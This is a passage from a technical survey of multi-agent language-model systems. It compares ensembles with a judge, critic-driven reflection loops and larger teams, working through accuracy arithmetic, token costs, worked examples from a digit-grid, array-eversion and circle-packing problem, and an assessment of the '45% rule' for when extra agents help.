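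Their main system lets the models discuss each problem. With the same discussion plans, the mixed team scored 66.7%, while a team of three o3-mini copies scored 56.0%. With other models, on three knowledge and logic benchmarks, the mixed team led a team of identical copies by only 1.9 points. These gains come from discussion as well as variety, so they don't show what an ensemble of isolated solvers would gain.

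Choosing models by how differently they behave also helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the most diverse ensembles gave fewer wrong answers than ensembles of equal capability on all ten benchmarks, and more right answers on nine. On the other, Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer right ones, because more votes ended without a winner.

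### What the judge reads and returns

A judge can read less when answers are easy to check. The rLLM tutorial uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 50 = 150. Its judge reads only the proposed equations and the rules, then returns the number of the solution it chose. A judge can check an equation without the reasoning behind it, but it needs the reasoning to check an answer like "45" to a competition problem.

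Long solutions make the judge's work slower and more expensive. During training, *MetaAgent-X* rewards agents for marking the start and end of their messages to other agents, because without this reward they tended to forward everything they had written. Pappu and colleagues ask for a certificate, a short argument that another agent can check step by step. Their judge looks for specific flaws in each certificate and is told not to solve the problem itself.

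That instruction matters because a judge that solves the problem first may prefer a solver that shares its mistake. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A judge that uses the same model as the solvers is the extreme case of this similarity.

Most judges select one of the candidate answers, but some write a new one. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a biomedical question-answering system whose judge reads the question, the retrieved documents and all the candidate answers. It scores each candidate for correctness, faithfulness to the documents and completeness, then either picks one or merges several. Merging makes sense for a long answer, where one candidate may contain a point that another missed, but less so for a single number.

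A judge that writes its own answer can be right when every solver was wrong, so Chen's ceiling no longer applies, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. This approach scored above the vote in one of the two mixture-of-agents experiments on MMLU-Pro and well below it in the other. A builder who lets the judge write answers should record how often the final answer matches none of the candidates, and how often those new answers are right.

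Two simple rules cut unnecessary judging. Before the judge starts, the system in *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) discards runs that crashed or ended without a well-formed answer. The system in *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) skips the judge when all the candidates agree.

### How often judges choose well

Pappu and colleagues report how often the candidates included a right answer and how often the system returned one. On the knowledge and logic benchmarks, the figures were 87.9% and 72.8%, so the judge found the right answer in 83% of the cases where there was one. On mathematics and physics, they were 75.2% and 66.7%, so the judge found it in 89% of such cases. On individual benchmarks, the judge's success rate ranged from 71% on a set of logic puzzles to 97% on AIME 2026.

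At s = 83%, the judge in the three-solver example would score 65% with independent solvers, 15 points above the vote. With correlated solvers it would score 47%, the same as the vote. The second figure slightly understates the judge's accuracy, because correlated solvers more often supply two or three copies of the right answer, which makes it easier to find. However, Pappu and colleagues' judge read up to ten candidates, several of which may have been right.

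Weaker judges do much worse. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, a 7-billion-parameter judge chose among four answers to each of 500 grade-school mathematics problems. It scored 56.8%, compared with 55.4% for always taking the first answer, a difference of seven problems.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. With four responses to each prompt, the judge achieved 21% of the gain that perfect selection would give over a random pick. In the three-solver example, that would raise accuracy from 40% to only 48%, slightly below the result from voting.

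Part of the problem was that the judge scored each response separately on a coarse scale, which produced ties in 67% of comparisons. On a smaller task with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the gain it captured from 21% to 61%. But direct comparison gets harder with more candidates. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges assessing the work of research agents were less accurate at finding one sound run among several flawed ones than at comparing a single pair.

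More candidates can still help if the judge scores them accurately. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge scored responses to open-ended questions and the system kept the highest-scoring one. The system's lead over a single response grew from 7.8 points with four responses to 17.2 points with forty. The average response didn't improve, so the gain came from selection. However, another language model graded the results, and it may have shared some of the judge's preferences.

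Adding judges does little because, like copies of a solver, they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%.

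The solvers and the judge can also be trained. In the rLLM tutorial, each solver is rewarded if its own answer is right, and the judge is rewarded if the answer it picks is right. This trains the judge on selection alone, but it can learn only from problems where at least one solver was right and another was wrong. *MetaAgent-X* instead gives every agent in a run the same reward, based on the final answer, so a solver with a wrong answer is still rewarded when the judge picks a right one.

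### What the ensemble costs

In the running example, a problem is 500 tokens long, a solution takes 2,000, and a written token costs five times as much as a read one. Suppose the judge writes 500 tokens.

| | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three solvers | 1,500 | 6,000 | 31,500 |
| Judge | 6,500 | 500 | 9,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 6,500 | 40,500 |

The total cost is about 3.9 times that of one run. The judge costs slightly less than a fourth solver, so the fair baseline at equal cost is a four-sample vote, which costs 42,000 units. Matching total tokens instead would give the single agent nearly six samples.

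If wrong answers never coincide, the four-sample vote scores 61% with independent solvers and 51% with correlated ones. To match those scores, the judge has to find the right answer 78% and 90% of the time, respectively. Wrong answers often do coincide, which lowers both the vote's score and the accuracy the judge needs. The judges in Pappu and colleagues' experiments would exceed 78% on six of the eight benchmarks and 90% on four.

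The ensemble adds little waiting because the solvers run in parallel. If latency depends mainly on the number of tokens generated in sequence, a single run takes 2,000 steps and the ensemble takes 2,500. Adding up the time of all four calls would give 6,500, so a latency figure means little unless the evaluator says how it was calculated.

The judge has to wait for the slowest solver. *A Two-Tier Perspective* offers two ways to avoid this. The system can return the first valid answer without using a judge, or it can start judging once a set number of valid answers has arrived. Either approach could leave out the only correct answer.

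### The digit grid in detail

*MetaAgent-X* ran an ensemble on the digit-grid problem in which the judge was worth using. The three solvers returned 90, 45 and no answer, and the judge, told to check each solution's reasoning and select one answer, correctly chose 45. The designer gave every solver the whole problem, with both equations written out correctly. The solvers' prompts differed mainly in whether they called for algebra, geometric intuition or counting arguments as the preferred approach.

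The algebraic solver miscopied the second equation, the one for the columns, as

10(a + c) + (d + e) + (b + f) = 99,

which counts b once instead of ten times. The first equation makes b + e equal 9, so b cancels out of the miscopied version and seemed free to take any of ten values. The geometric solver's correct copy kept b and led to a + b + c = 8. If a is 0 there are nine choices for b, if a is 1 there are eight, and so on down to one, which makes 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45.

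Checking a single example would have exposed the algebraic solver's error. Its count includes the grid with 018 above 981, whose rows add up to 999 but whose columns, 09, 18 and 81, add up to 108 instead of 99. Only nine of the solver's 90 grids, those with b = 0, meet both conditions. Both solvers that finished reported high confidence, so choosing by stated confidence would not have helped.

This was one of the problems with exactly one right answer, where a judge can help most. A short program could also have solved it with less computation, by trying all million ways of filling the grid and counting the valid ones, but none of the agents had tools.

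The outcome also depended on the solvers making different mistakes. On another AIME 2024 problem, about circles packed into a corner of a triangle, the judge in an earlier version of the system repeated a solver's faulty geometry, and the ensemble produced no valid answer.

### Signs of failure in the logs

Total accuracy may not show whether an ensemble is helping. To check, a builder needs to record each solver's answer, the order in which the judge saw the answers, and the judge's choice.

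The first thing to check is how often the solvers agree immediately. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that the agents in DyLAN agreed unanimously from the start in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. If an ensemble's solvers agree on over 90% of problems, a judge that selects one of their answers can change the result on fewer than 10%, yet the builder pays for every solver on every problem. Skipping the judge when the solvers agree saves 9,000 of the 40,500 units in the running example.

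Unanimous judges can also be wrong. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time they all agreed.

Another sign is that the judge favours the first answer it reads. Jwalapuram and colleagues found this in MAS-Zero, which tries four standard methods on each problem, redesigns its team over five more rounds, and then has a verifier choose among the nine results. With GPT-4o, the verifier chose the first result, a single chain of thought, in over 45% of cases, compared with 11% for an even spread. It chose results from the five later rounds in less than 15% of cases, compared with 56% for an even spread, even though those rounds accounted for most of the extra work.

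These counts alone can't prove position bias, because the plain chain of thought always came first. The verifier may have preferred short, simple solutions, or the redesigned teams may have been worse.

Experiments that control the order do find position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders, and swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. The rate may be lower for mathematics, where one solution contains an error, because judging summaries is partly a matter of taste. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), the preference for early positions grew as the list of options got longer, even though the right answers were spread evenly across positions. This is another reason to keep the number of candidates small.

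Shuffling the solutions before each judge call prevents the judge's position bias from favouring any one solver, and makes the bias easy to measure. With three solutions in random order, an unbiased judge should choose each position about a third of the time. Shuffling doesn't make the individual verdicts more accurate, though. A builder can also run the judge on two different orderings and fall back on the vote if the verdicts differ, but the second call uses another 9,000 units, nearly as many as one more solver.

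## Running reflection with a critic

An ensemble uses its extra calls to make separate attempts at a problem, whereas reflection uses them to revise one attempt one or more times. Reflection can correct a wrong answer, but it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often each happens.

### Setting up the loop

The solver's first step is the same as a single agent's, so the design choices begin with the critic. As with a judge, a critic that uses the solver's model tends to share its mistakes. A different model may catch more of them if it is good enough at the task.

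Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of model matters in each role. They gave three models of about 7 billion parameters identical inputs and had them fill one role at a time. The models scored within about one point of each other as planners and as aggregators of other agents' answers. As revisers, they scored between 79.3% and 92.1% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The reviser writes both the criticism and the corrected solution, so we don't know which of the two jobs needs the stronger model.

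The critic can continue the solver's conversation or start in a fresh context. In a shared context, it reads the reasoning that led to a mistake and may make the same mistake. In a fresh context, it reads only what the system passes on, which may leave out something it needs, such as the output of a program the solver ran. The verifier role in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) reads one candidate answer, the original problem and as little else as the check requires. It breaks the answer into claims, runs at least one independent check where it can, and returns a verdict with reasons, but it doesn't repair the answer.

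A useful critique identifies where the error is. In 2024 Gladys Tyen and colleagues found that models were poor at finding reasoning errors but could often correct them when given their location, a result that *AhaPro* (2026) also cites. Newer systems therefore require the critic to give the location. The verifier in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) must give the position of each fault it finds in a proof, with evidence. In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), the solver receives the first critical error, the tool output that exposed it, an explanation of why the claim fails and the point where the correction should begin.

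### The repair rate and the spoil rate

Let p be the solver's accuracy before revision. Suppose one round of reflection repairs a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a right one with probability b. Accuracy after the round is then

p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a,

and the change is (1 − p) × a − p × b. Revision helps only while p is below a / (a + b).

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 67%. A solver that is right 40% of the time keeps 36 points and gains 12 from repairs, so its accuracy rises to 48%. A solver that is right 80% of the time keeps 72 points and gains only 4, so its accuracy falls to 76%. The critic is equally good in both cases, but the stronger solver leaves fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil.

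Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves the same threshold for rounds of debate and shows that, if the rates stay constant, each round moves accuracy closer to the threshold without crossing it. In the example, the weaker solver's accuracy rises from 40% to 48%, 54% and 58%, while the stronger one's falls from 80% to 76%, 73% and 71%. Real rates probably don't stay constant, because the errors left after one round are ones the critic has already failed to fix.

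Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates in 29 open-weight models. Each model answered a question, then was asked to check its own answer without tools or a separate critic. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. At these rates, revising lowers accuracy when the model starts above 87%. It started at 89%, and revising lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points.

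Llama 3.1 8B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it started at only 17%. This model normally scores far higher on GSM8K, so some of the gain probably came from a second chance to give a complete, readable answer.

Even a fresh attempt that ignores the old answer has a repair rate and a spoil rate. Take the correlated solvers from the ensemble example, each right on 75% of the easy half of the problems and 5% of the hard half. A new attempt succeeds about 20% of the time after a wrong one and fails about 29% of the time after a right one. A critic with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 therefore repairs about as many errors as asking again, but spoils fewer right answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asks evaluators to run such a control, without messages between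 agents, before they credit the messages with any change.

### Why unit tests change the arithmetic

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected result. Suppose the system tests each revision, accepts it if it passes, and otherwise keeps the draft. If the tests wrongly let through a fraction e of the spoiled programs, the spoil rate falls from b to b × e, and the threshold becomes

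a / (a + b × e).

With perfect tests, e is zero and the threshold is 100%, so revision can't lower accuracy at any starting level. If the tests miss one spoiled program in ten, the threshold is 95%, and the solver that starts at 80% rises to 83% instead of falling to 76%. Tests that wrongly reject one good repair in ten barely change the threshold, but they make the gain smaller.

For mathematical proofs, the equivalent check is done in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. In *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), when Lean rejects a proof, a corrector agent writes a new prompt containing the theorem, the failed proof and Lean's error messages. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes Aleph Prover, which plans subproblems, checks them in Lean and updates its plan. Paired with GPT-5.2, Aleph Prover solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university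 mathematics competition.

Even proofs that compile in Lean need some further checking. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* warns that such a proof can use a disallowed axiom, which means that it assumes something it should have proved or was not allowed to assume. Similarly, a wrong program can pass a thin set of tests.

A fair single-agent baseline gets the same tests, so it can write several programs and submit one that passes. With perfect tests and a = 0.2, one round of reflection raises the success rate from 40% to 52%. Two samples from the correlated solvers also reach 52%, and they use fewer tokens than a solver, a critic and a revision. Once the tests have removed the risk that a revision spoils a correct program, the critic is worth its tokens only if its advice repairs more programs than a fresh attempt would.

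### When to stop

A loop with an outside check can stop as soon as the solution passes. It still needs a limit on attempts, because the solver can't solve some problems. *Gödel's Poetry* allows two corrections per pass and up to 32 passes by default. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* sets a default of five attempts and tells the agent to report the task as incomplete if none succeeds, rather than present its last attempt as a success.

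Without an outside check, the loop relies on the critic's approval, and a builder can require that approval more than once. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) applies such a loop to olympiad proofs, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as both solver and verifier. The loop returns a proof once it has passed five checks in a row, and any failed check sends the proof back for repair. The loop stops without returning a proof after ten consecutive failures or 30 iterations. The evaluators ran up to 100 copies of the loop on each problem until at least one returned a proof, and on two problems in the advanced set none did.

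If a verifier misses a given fault half the time and its misses are independent, a proof with that fault passes five checks about 3% of the time. Checks by the same model are not independent, so the true figure is higher. Requiring five passes also rejects more sound proofs. A verifier that wrongly rejects a sound proof 10% of the time will pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time, and each wrong rejection gives the model a chance to introduce an error.

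### What one round costs

Suppose that in the running example the critic writes 500 tokens.

| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 500 | 2,000 | 10,500 |
| Critic | 2,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Revision | 3,000 | 2,000 | 13,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,500 | 28,500 |

One round of reflection costs about 2.7 times as much as a single run, compared with 3.9 times for an ensemble of three solvers and a judge. But reflection is slower than the ensemble because each step must wait for the previous one to finish. It writes 4,500 tokens in sequence, 2.25 times as many as a single run, while the ensemble writes 2,500 in sequence.

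The baseline closest in cost is a three-sample vote, at 31,500 units. With solvers that are right 40% of the time, that vote scored between 47% and 50% in the ensemble example. Reflection with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 scores 48%, so a critic of this quality gives the builder no clear reason to choose reflection over voting.

If the critic approves half the drafts and the system skips those revisions, average use falls to 22,000 units. A second full round adds another 18,000 units, or 23,000 if every agent rereads the whole history. In the example, the second round raises accuracy by about 6 points, compared with 8 for the first.

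Li and colleagues found that reflection scored higher than debate and used far fewer tokens on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.9% alone, 90.3% with debate and 91.8% with reflection. Failures were concentrated among the problems that used the most tokens, so a long run more often meant that the model was stuck than that the extra work was helping.

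### The array-eversion program

*MetaAgent-X* includes a reflection run on a programming problem from the CodeContests benchmark. An eversion moves every element no larger than the array's last element to the front and puts the rest after them, keeping the original order within each group. The program has to count the eversions needed before the array stops changing. For example, [2, 4, 1, 5, 3] becomes [2, 1, 3, 4, 5] and then stays the same, so the answer is 1.

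The designer predicted subtle behaviour and assigned a solver and a tester, both able to run Python. Its analysis included the false claim that the process ends when the array is sorted. The process ends when the last element is the largest, and the final array in the example isn't sorted.

The solver concluded that the last element never changes, then ran a simulator that gave the right answers on all three sample inputs. But it handed over an explanation instead of a finished program. The critic's most useful contribution was noticing this, because the solution would have failed without a program.

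Much of the rest of the critique was unreliable. For the array [5, 3, 2, 4, 1], the critic said the largest element above 1 is 4, when it is 5. The next step depends on the last element above 1 in array order, which is 4, so the critic still got that step right. It also said the solver had provided no code, although the solver had run a simulator. This was probably because the critic saw only the solver's closing message and not its tool calls. The designer had asked for thorough tests with edge cases, but the critic tested its own version only on the three samples.

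The solver's second answer used the right idea. Reading the array from right to left, it kept every element larger than all those it had already seen. The correct output is the length of this list minus one, but the program stepped through the list instead, searching again from the start at every step. On a strictly decreasing array of 200,000 elements, the largest size the problem allows, that means about 20 billion comparisons, which would take Python many minutes.

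The program passed the evaluation's single test, so *MetaAgent-X* counts the run as a success. The repair fixed a real fault, but checking that the reply contains a program would have caught the same fault with much less compute. A test with a large input would probably have rejected the final version.

### The circle-packing problem

The second case comes from AIME 2024. Eight circles of radius 34 stand in a row along side AC of a triangle ABC, each touching the next, and the two end circles touch AB and BC. A row of 2,024 circles of radius 1 fits in the same way. The task is to find the radius of the triangle's inscribed circle. The problem text omits that the row rests on AC, so the agents had to work this out.

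Let L be the length of AC and r the radius of the inscribed circle. The centres of n circles of radius ρ lie at height ρ above AC. The centres of the end circles lie on the lines that halve the angles at A and C, and these lines meet at height r. By similar triangles, the distance between the end centres is L(r − ρ)/r, and since neighbouring centres are 2ρ apart,

L(r − ρ)/r = 2ρ(n − 1).

The equations for the two rows have right-hand sides of 476 and 4,046. Dividing the second equation by the first removes L and leaves (r − 1)/(r − 34) = 17/2, so r = 192/5. The exam answer is the numerator plus the denominator, 197.

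An earlier version of the *MetaAgent-X* model, trained only by imitation, assigned the problem to an ensemble with a judge. One solver packed the circles into the angle at B and arrived at 34 = 253. It recognised this as impossible but kept trying variants of the same formula. The judge applied a different formula to the same wrong arrangement and got a sine of about −53, although a sine can't go below −1. It ended without a valid answer.

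The final model, trained further with reinforcement learning, assigned a solver and a critic. The solver first placed the line of centres at height r − ρ above AC instead of ρ, which led to the false equation 14 = 4046. The critic identified this distance as the faulty assumption and suggested similar triangles. It also misread the problem and claimed that the two rows touch different pairs of sides. The solver ignored that claim, set up the correct equation and got 197.

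*MetaAgent-X* presents this as a case where reflection repaired an error that an ensemble could not. But the two runs also used different model weights, and the designers gave their teams different hints. The ensemble's designer wrongly told one solver to imagine the circles packed into the angle at B, while the reflection team's designer correctly told the solver that the centres lie on a line parallel to the third side.

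The solver had also found the contradiction, and correctly identified the assumption that caused it, before the critic responded. Reflection most clearly helped by giving the solver another turn to act on that discovery. A single agent allowed to continue might have done the same.

### Can models correct themselves without outside help?

In 2023, papers on early methods such as Self-Refine reported gains from having a model criticise and revise its own work. Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al.) found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback and sometimes abandoned right answers. Some of the earlier gains had depended on telling the model whether its answer was correct, which a deployed system can't do.

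Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer and then revise without outside feedback. Pooled over the models, revision improved the results on every benchmark. They compared revision with a single answer, not with a vote that used the same amount of computation, so the extra computation may explain part of the gain.

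The results of revision depended heavily on the task. In logic puzzles that require choosing true or false values to satisfy a formula, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 74% of its wrong answers and spoiled none of its right ones. On multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it repaired 20% of its wrong answers and spoiled 38% of its right ones. That puts the threshold at 34%, and the model's accuracy went from 35.0% to 34.5%. In the puzzles, a model can substitute its values into the formula, which is close to an outside check but needs no tool. Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy each subtask of BIG-Bench Extra Hard is to verify, and the subtasks rated easier to verify tended to gain more from revision.

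Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. In a test of eleven models on BoolQ, all five revision instructions lowered average accuracy, and neutral wording lowered it the least. Under stronger pressure to change their answers, models changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

One remedy is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, that use features such as the model's confidence in its first answer to decide whether to ask for a revision. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ without revision, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% with a gate. For another model, on a causal reasoning task, the gate blocked every useful revision and left accuracy at 56.1%, while always revising would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because it is unclear from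 the records whether every gate was tested on data that wasn't used to train it.

Reasoning models already check their work within one chain of thought. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate answer in such chains with the final one and found that final accuracy depended mostly on whether the first candidate was right. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

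An external reviser can lower the score of a model that already thinks before answering. In Li and colleagues' experiments, reflection raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval by 4.9 points when the model answered without thinking first. With thinking switched on, the model solved 157 of the 164 problems alone and 150 with reflection. At that starting accuracy, reflection breaks even only if it is about 22 times as likely to repair a wrong program as to spoil a right one.

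Reflection can still help reasoning models on tasks they find hard. In Zhang's tests, Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost four correct answers on GSM8K, where it started at 92% accuracy, but gained 7.3 points on the causal reasoning task, where it started at 64%. About half of its first answers on GSM8K hit the token limit before the reasoning was complete, so that result is weak evidence about revision when the model has room to finish.

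Training can change both rates, but it can easily improve one at the expense of the other. *Critique-RL* (2025) trained a critic on GSM8K with rewards based only on the solver's answers before and after revision. Some critics became too cautious and encouraged the solver to keep its answers. Others became aggressive, which repaired more wrong answers but put more right ones at risk.

Two projects from 2026 design the reward to avoid this. *ReCrit* (2026) trains the model that responds to criticism and scores four outcomes separately: keeping a right answer, keeping a wrong one, correcting a wrong one and abandoning a right one. A reward based only on the final answer would be the same for a model that abandoned a right answer and one that never found it. During training, the model receives criticism that opposes, supports or is neutral towards its answer, chosen at random, so agreeing with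 every objection isn't a good strategy.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains the critic instead, for tasks that have no answer to check, such as open-ended writing. The critic earns a reward only if its feedback identifies a real weakness, the solver follows the feedback and the revision improves on that point. The method then trains the solver on the successful revisions and trains the critic again, because feedback that suited the old solver may not suit the improved one.

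## Which problems gain from more agents

Reflection helps when the solver is weak, because a strong solver makes few mistakes to fix. Several groups have looked for a similar rule for all kinds of teams that would predict from the task and the model whether extra agents will help. The best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the problems. That rule did poorly in a new setting, and how a task divides into parts seems to matter at least as much as the single agent's accuracy.

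### Six benchmarks and five arrangements

The rule comes from Kim and colleagues, whose study appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. They chose tasks in which an agent has to act, look at the result and decide what to do next, because earlier comparisons had mostly used questions that a model can answer in one go. They ran models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements:

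- Single agent: one agent does everything.
- Independent: several agents work separately, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: a lead agent divides the work, hands it out over several rounds and checks what comes back.
- Decentralised: the agents debate as equals.
- Hybrid: a lead agent directs the others, who can also message each other.

The experiments covered 260 configurations, 180 from nine models on four benchmarks and 80 from eight models on two more. Every configuration had the same prompts and tools, and the agents in a team shared the number of steps allowed to a single agent.

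| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research by a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
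| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The best team scored 28 points higher than the single agent on financial analysis, a relative gain of 80.8%, and the worst team scored 40 points lower on PlanCraft, a relative loss of 70.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the best team was never more than 3.5 points ahead. The average change over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%. The "best team" column also overstates the benefit of teams, because it picks the best of four after the results are known.

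The agents' logs help explain the contrast between the two extremes. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, a second to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. On financial analysis, a single agent went through its sources one after another and covered them thinly. In the centralised team, one agent took regulation and news, another took company filings and a third took the effects on operations, without having to wait for one another. The lead agent combined their findings.

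Difficulty alone doesn't explain which problems gain from more agents. Kim and colleagues score the complexity of each benchmark from 0 to 1, and financial analysis (0.41) and PlanCraft (0.42) have almost the same score. The two benchmarks differ in that each step in PlanCraft depends on the one before.

Centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens as single agents, so the budgets were less equal than they look. The two succeeded about equally often over the whole study, 46.3% and 46.6% of the time, but the teams had only a third as many successes per thousand tokens. Any bias from the extra tokens favours the teams, which makes their losses more convincing and their gains less so.

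Larger teams also devote more of their effort to coordination. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. When Kim and colleagues varied team size from one agent to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debate among copies of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro worked best with fewer.

On BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company did better with strong workers and a weak lead agent than with the reverse, in all three model families tested. A builder who can afford only one strong model should probably make it a worker rather than the lead.

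### Where the 45% comes from

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that predicts a configuration's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. Two of its coefficients produce the rule. When the number of agents rises by one unit on a logarithmic scale, the predicted score changes by

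0.040 − 0.236 × S,

where S is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The change is zero at S = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which the paper converts to a score of about 45%. Below that, more agents raise the predicted score, and above it they lower it. A builder can apply the rule by running one agent on a sample of problems and counting how many it solves.

In the paper's own checks on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule correctly predicted the direction of the change in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The full equation picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out of the fit, compared with 54% for a version that used only the model's ability.

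But the equation accounts for only 37% of the variation in score among configurations left out of the fit. A much simpler equation, with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounts for 36%, so the single agent's score and all the coordination measures together add about one percentage point.

The threshold depends on the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, and the coefficient for that interaction is also fragile. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be alike, so they carry less information than 260 independent experiments would. The interaction is no longer statistically significant after a cluster-robust correction, which accounts for this similarity by treating each benchmark as one group.

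Kim and colleagues still call the 45% effect their most robust finding because the coefficient for the single agent's score remains significant (p = 0.004). But that coefficient is positive, which means only that all systems score higher on tasks that are easier for a single agent. The claim that returns turn negative depends on the interaction term. Another term that remains significant gives the claim some indirect support, since it suggests that arrangements prone to coordination failures do worse where the single agent is strong.

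The exact threshold is also uncertain. The 0.040 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could be zero. The 45% threshold is close to the average single-agent score in the study, and a different set of benchmarks would probably move it.

The evidence that teams help when a single agent scores below the 45% threshold comes mainly from financial analysis. On two other benchmarks with average single-agent scores below the threshold, the best teams gained three points and less than one point, respectively. The average single-agent score on Workbench is well above the threshold, yet the best team gained 3.5 points.

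Chance probably helped the rule match 15 of the 16 combinations, because each combination had only 20 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Yang and Shi (2026) simulated a check of this size in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* Fifteen matches out of 16 occurred in 4% of the simulations in which gains shrank with capability and in 1% of those in which they didn't. The result therefore favours the rule, but it was unlikely in either case.

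Kim and colleagues also report error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones. They attribute the centralised teams' lower figure to the lead agent, which checks results before combining them. All four figures are estimates, made from the tokens in the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not ratios of wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents.

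Independent teams came last on five of the six benchmarks, which still supports having something check the parts. In the regression, however, error amplification has no significant effect once the other measures are included.

### A test with simulated customers

In all six of those benchmarks, the agent has its whole task from the start. A customer service agent learns what the customer wants one message at a time and must follow a written policy. Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule in this setting in October 2026, after publishing their plan. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The score depends mainly on whether the company's database or the customer's phone ends up in the right state.

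Yang and Shi's team of agents had a planner that talked to the customer, a policy advisor that the planner could consult, and a database agent, which was the only one that could use the company's tools. All three used the same model as the single agent. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent wrote in a fairly long conversation. They ran 16 combinations of model and company this way, and the whole study, including follow-up experiments, had about 7,950 conversations.

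Thirteen combinations passed automatic checks that the team was running properly, for example that the token limit rarely cut off a call. The team scored lower than the single agent in twelve of them and level with it in the other. Across the twelve combinations in the main analysis, the team scored a weighted average of 28 points lower (95% interval 12 to 44 points lower). The worst result was for Gemini 3 Flash on the telephone company's tasks, where the single agent solved 91% and the team 11%.

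The 45% rule predicted the right direction in ten of the twelve clear cases. The single agent scored above 45% in all ten, so always using one agent would have been right too. Only the other two cases, where the single agent was clearly below 45%, could test whether the rule was better than always using one agent. In those, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent.

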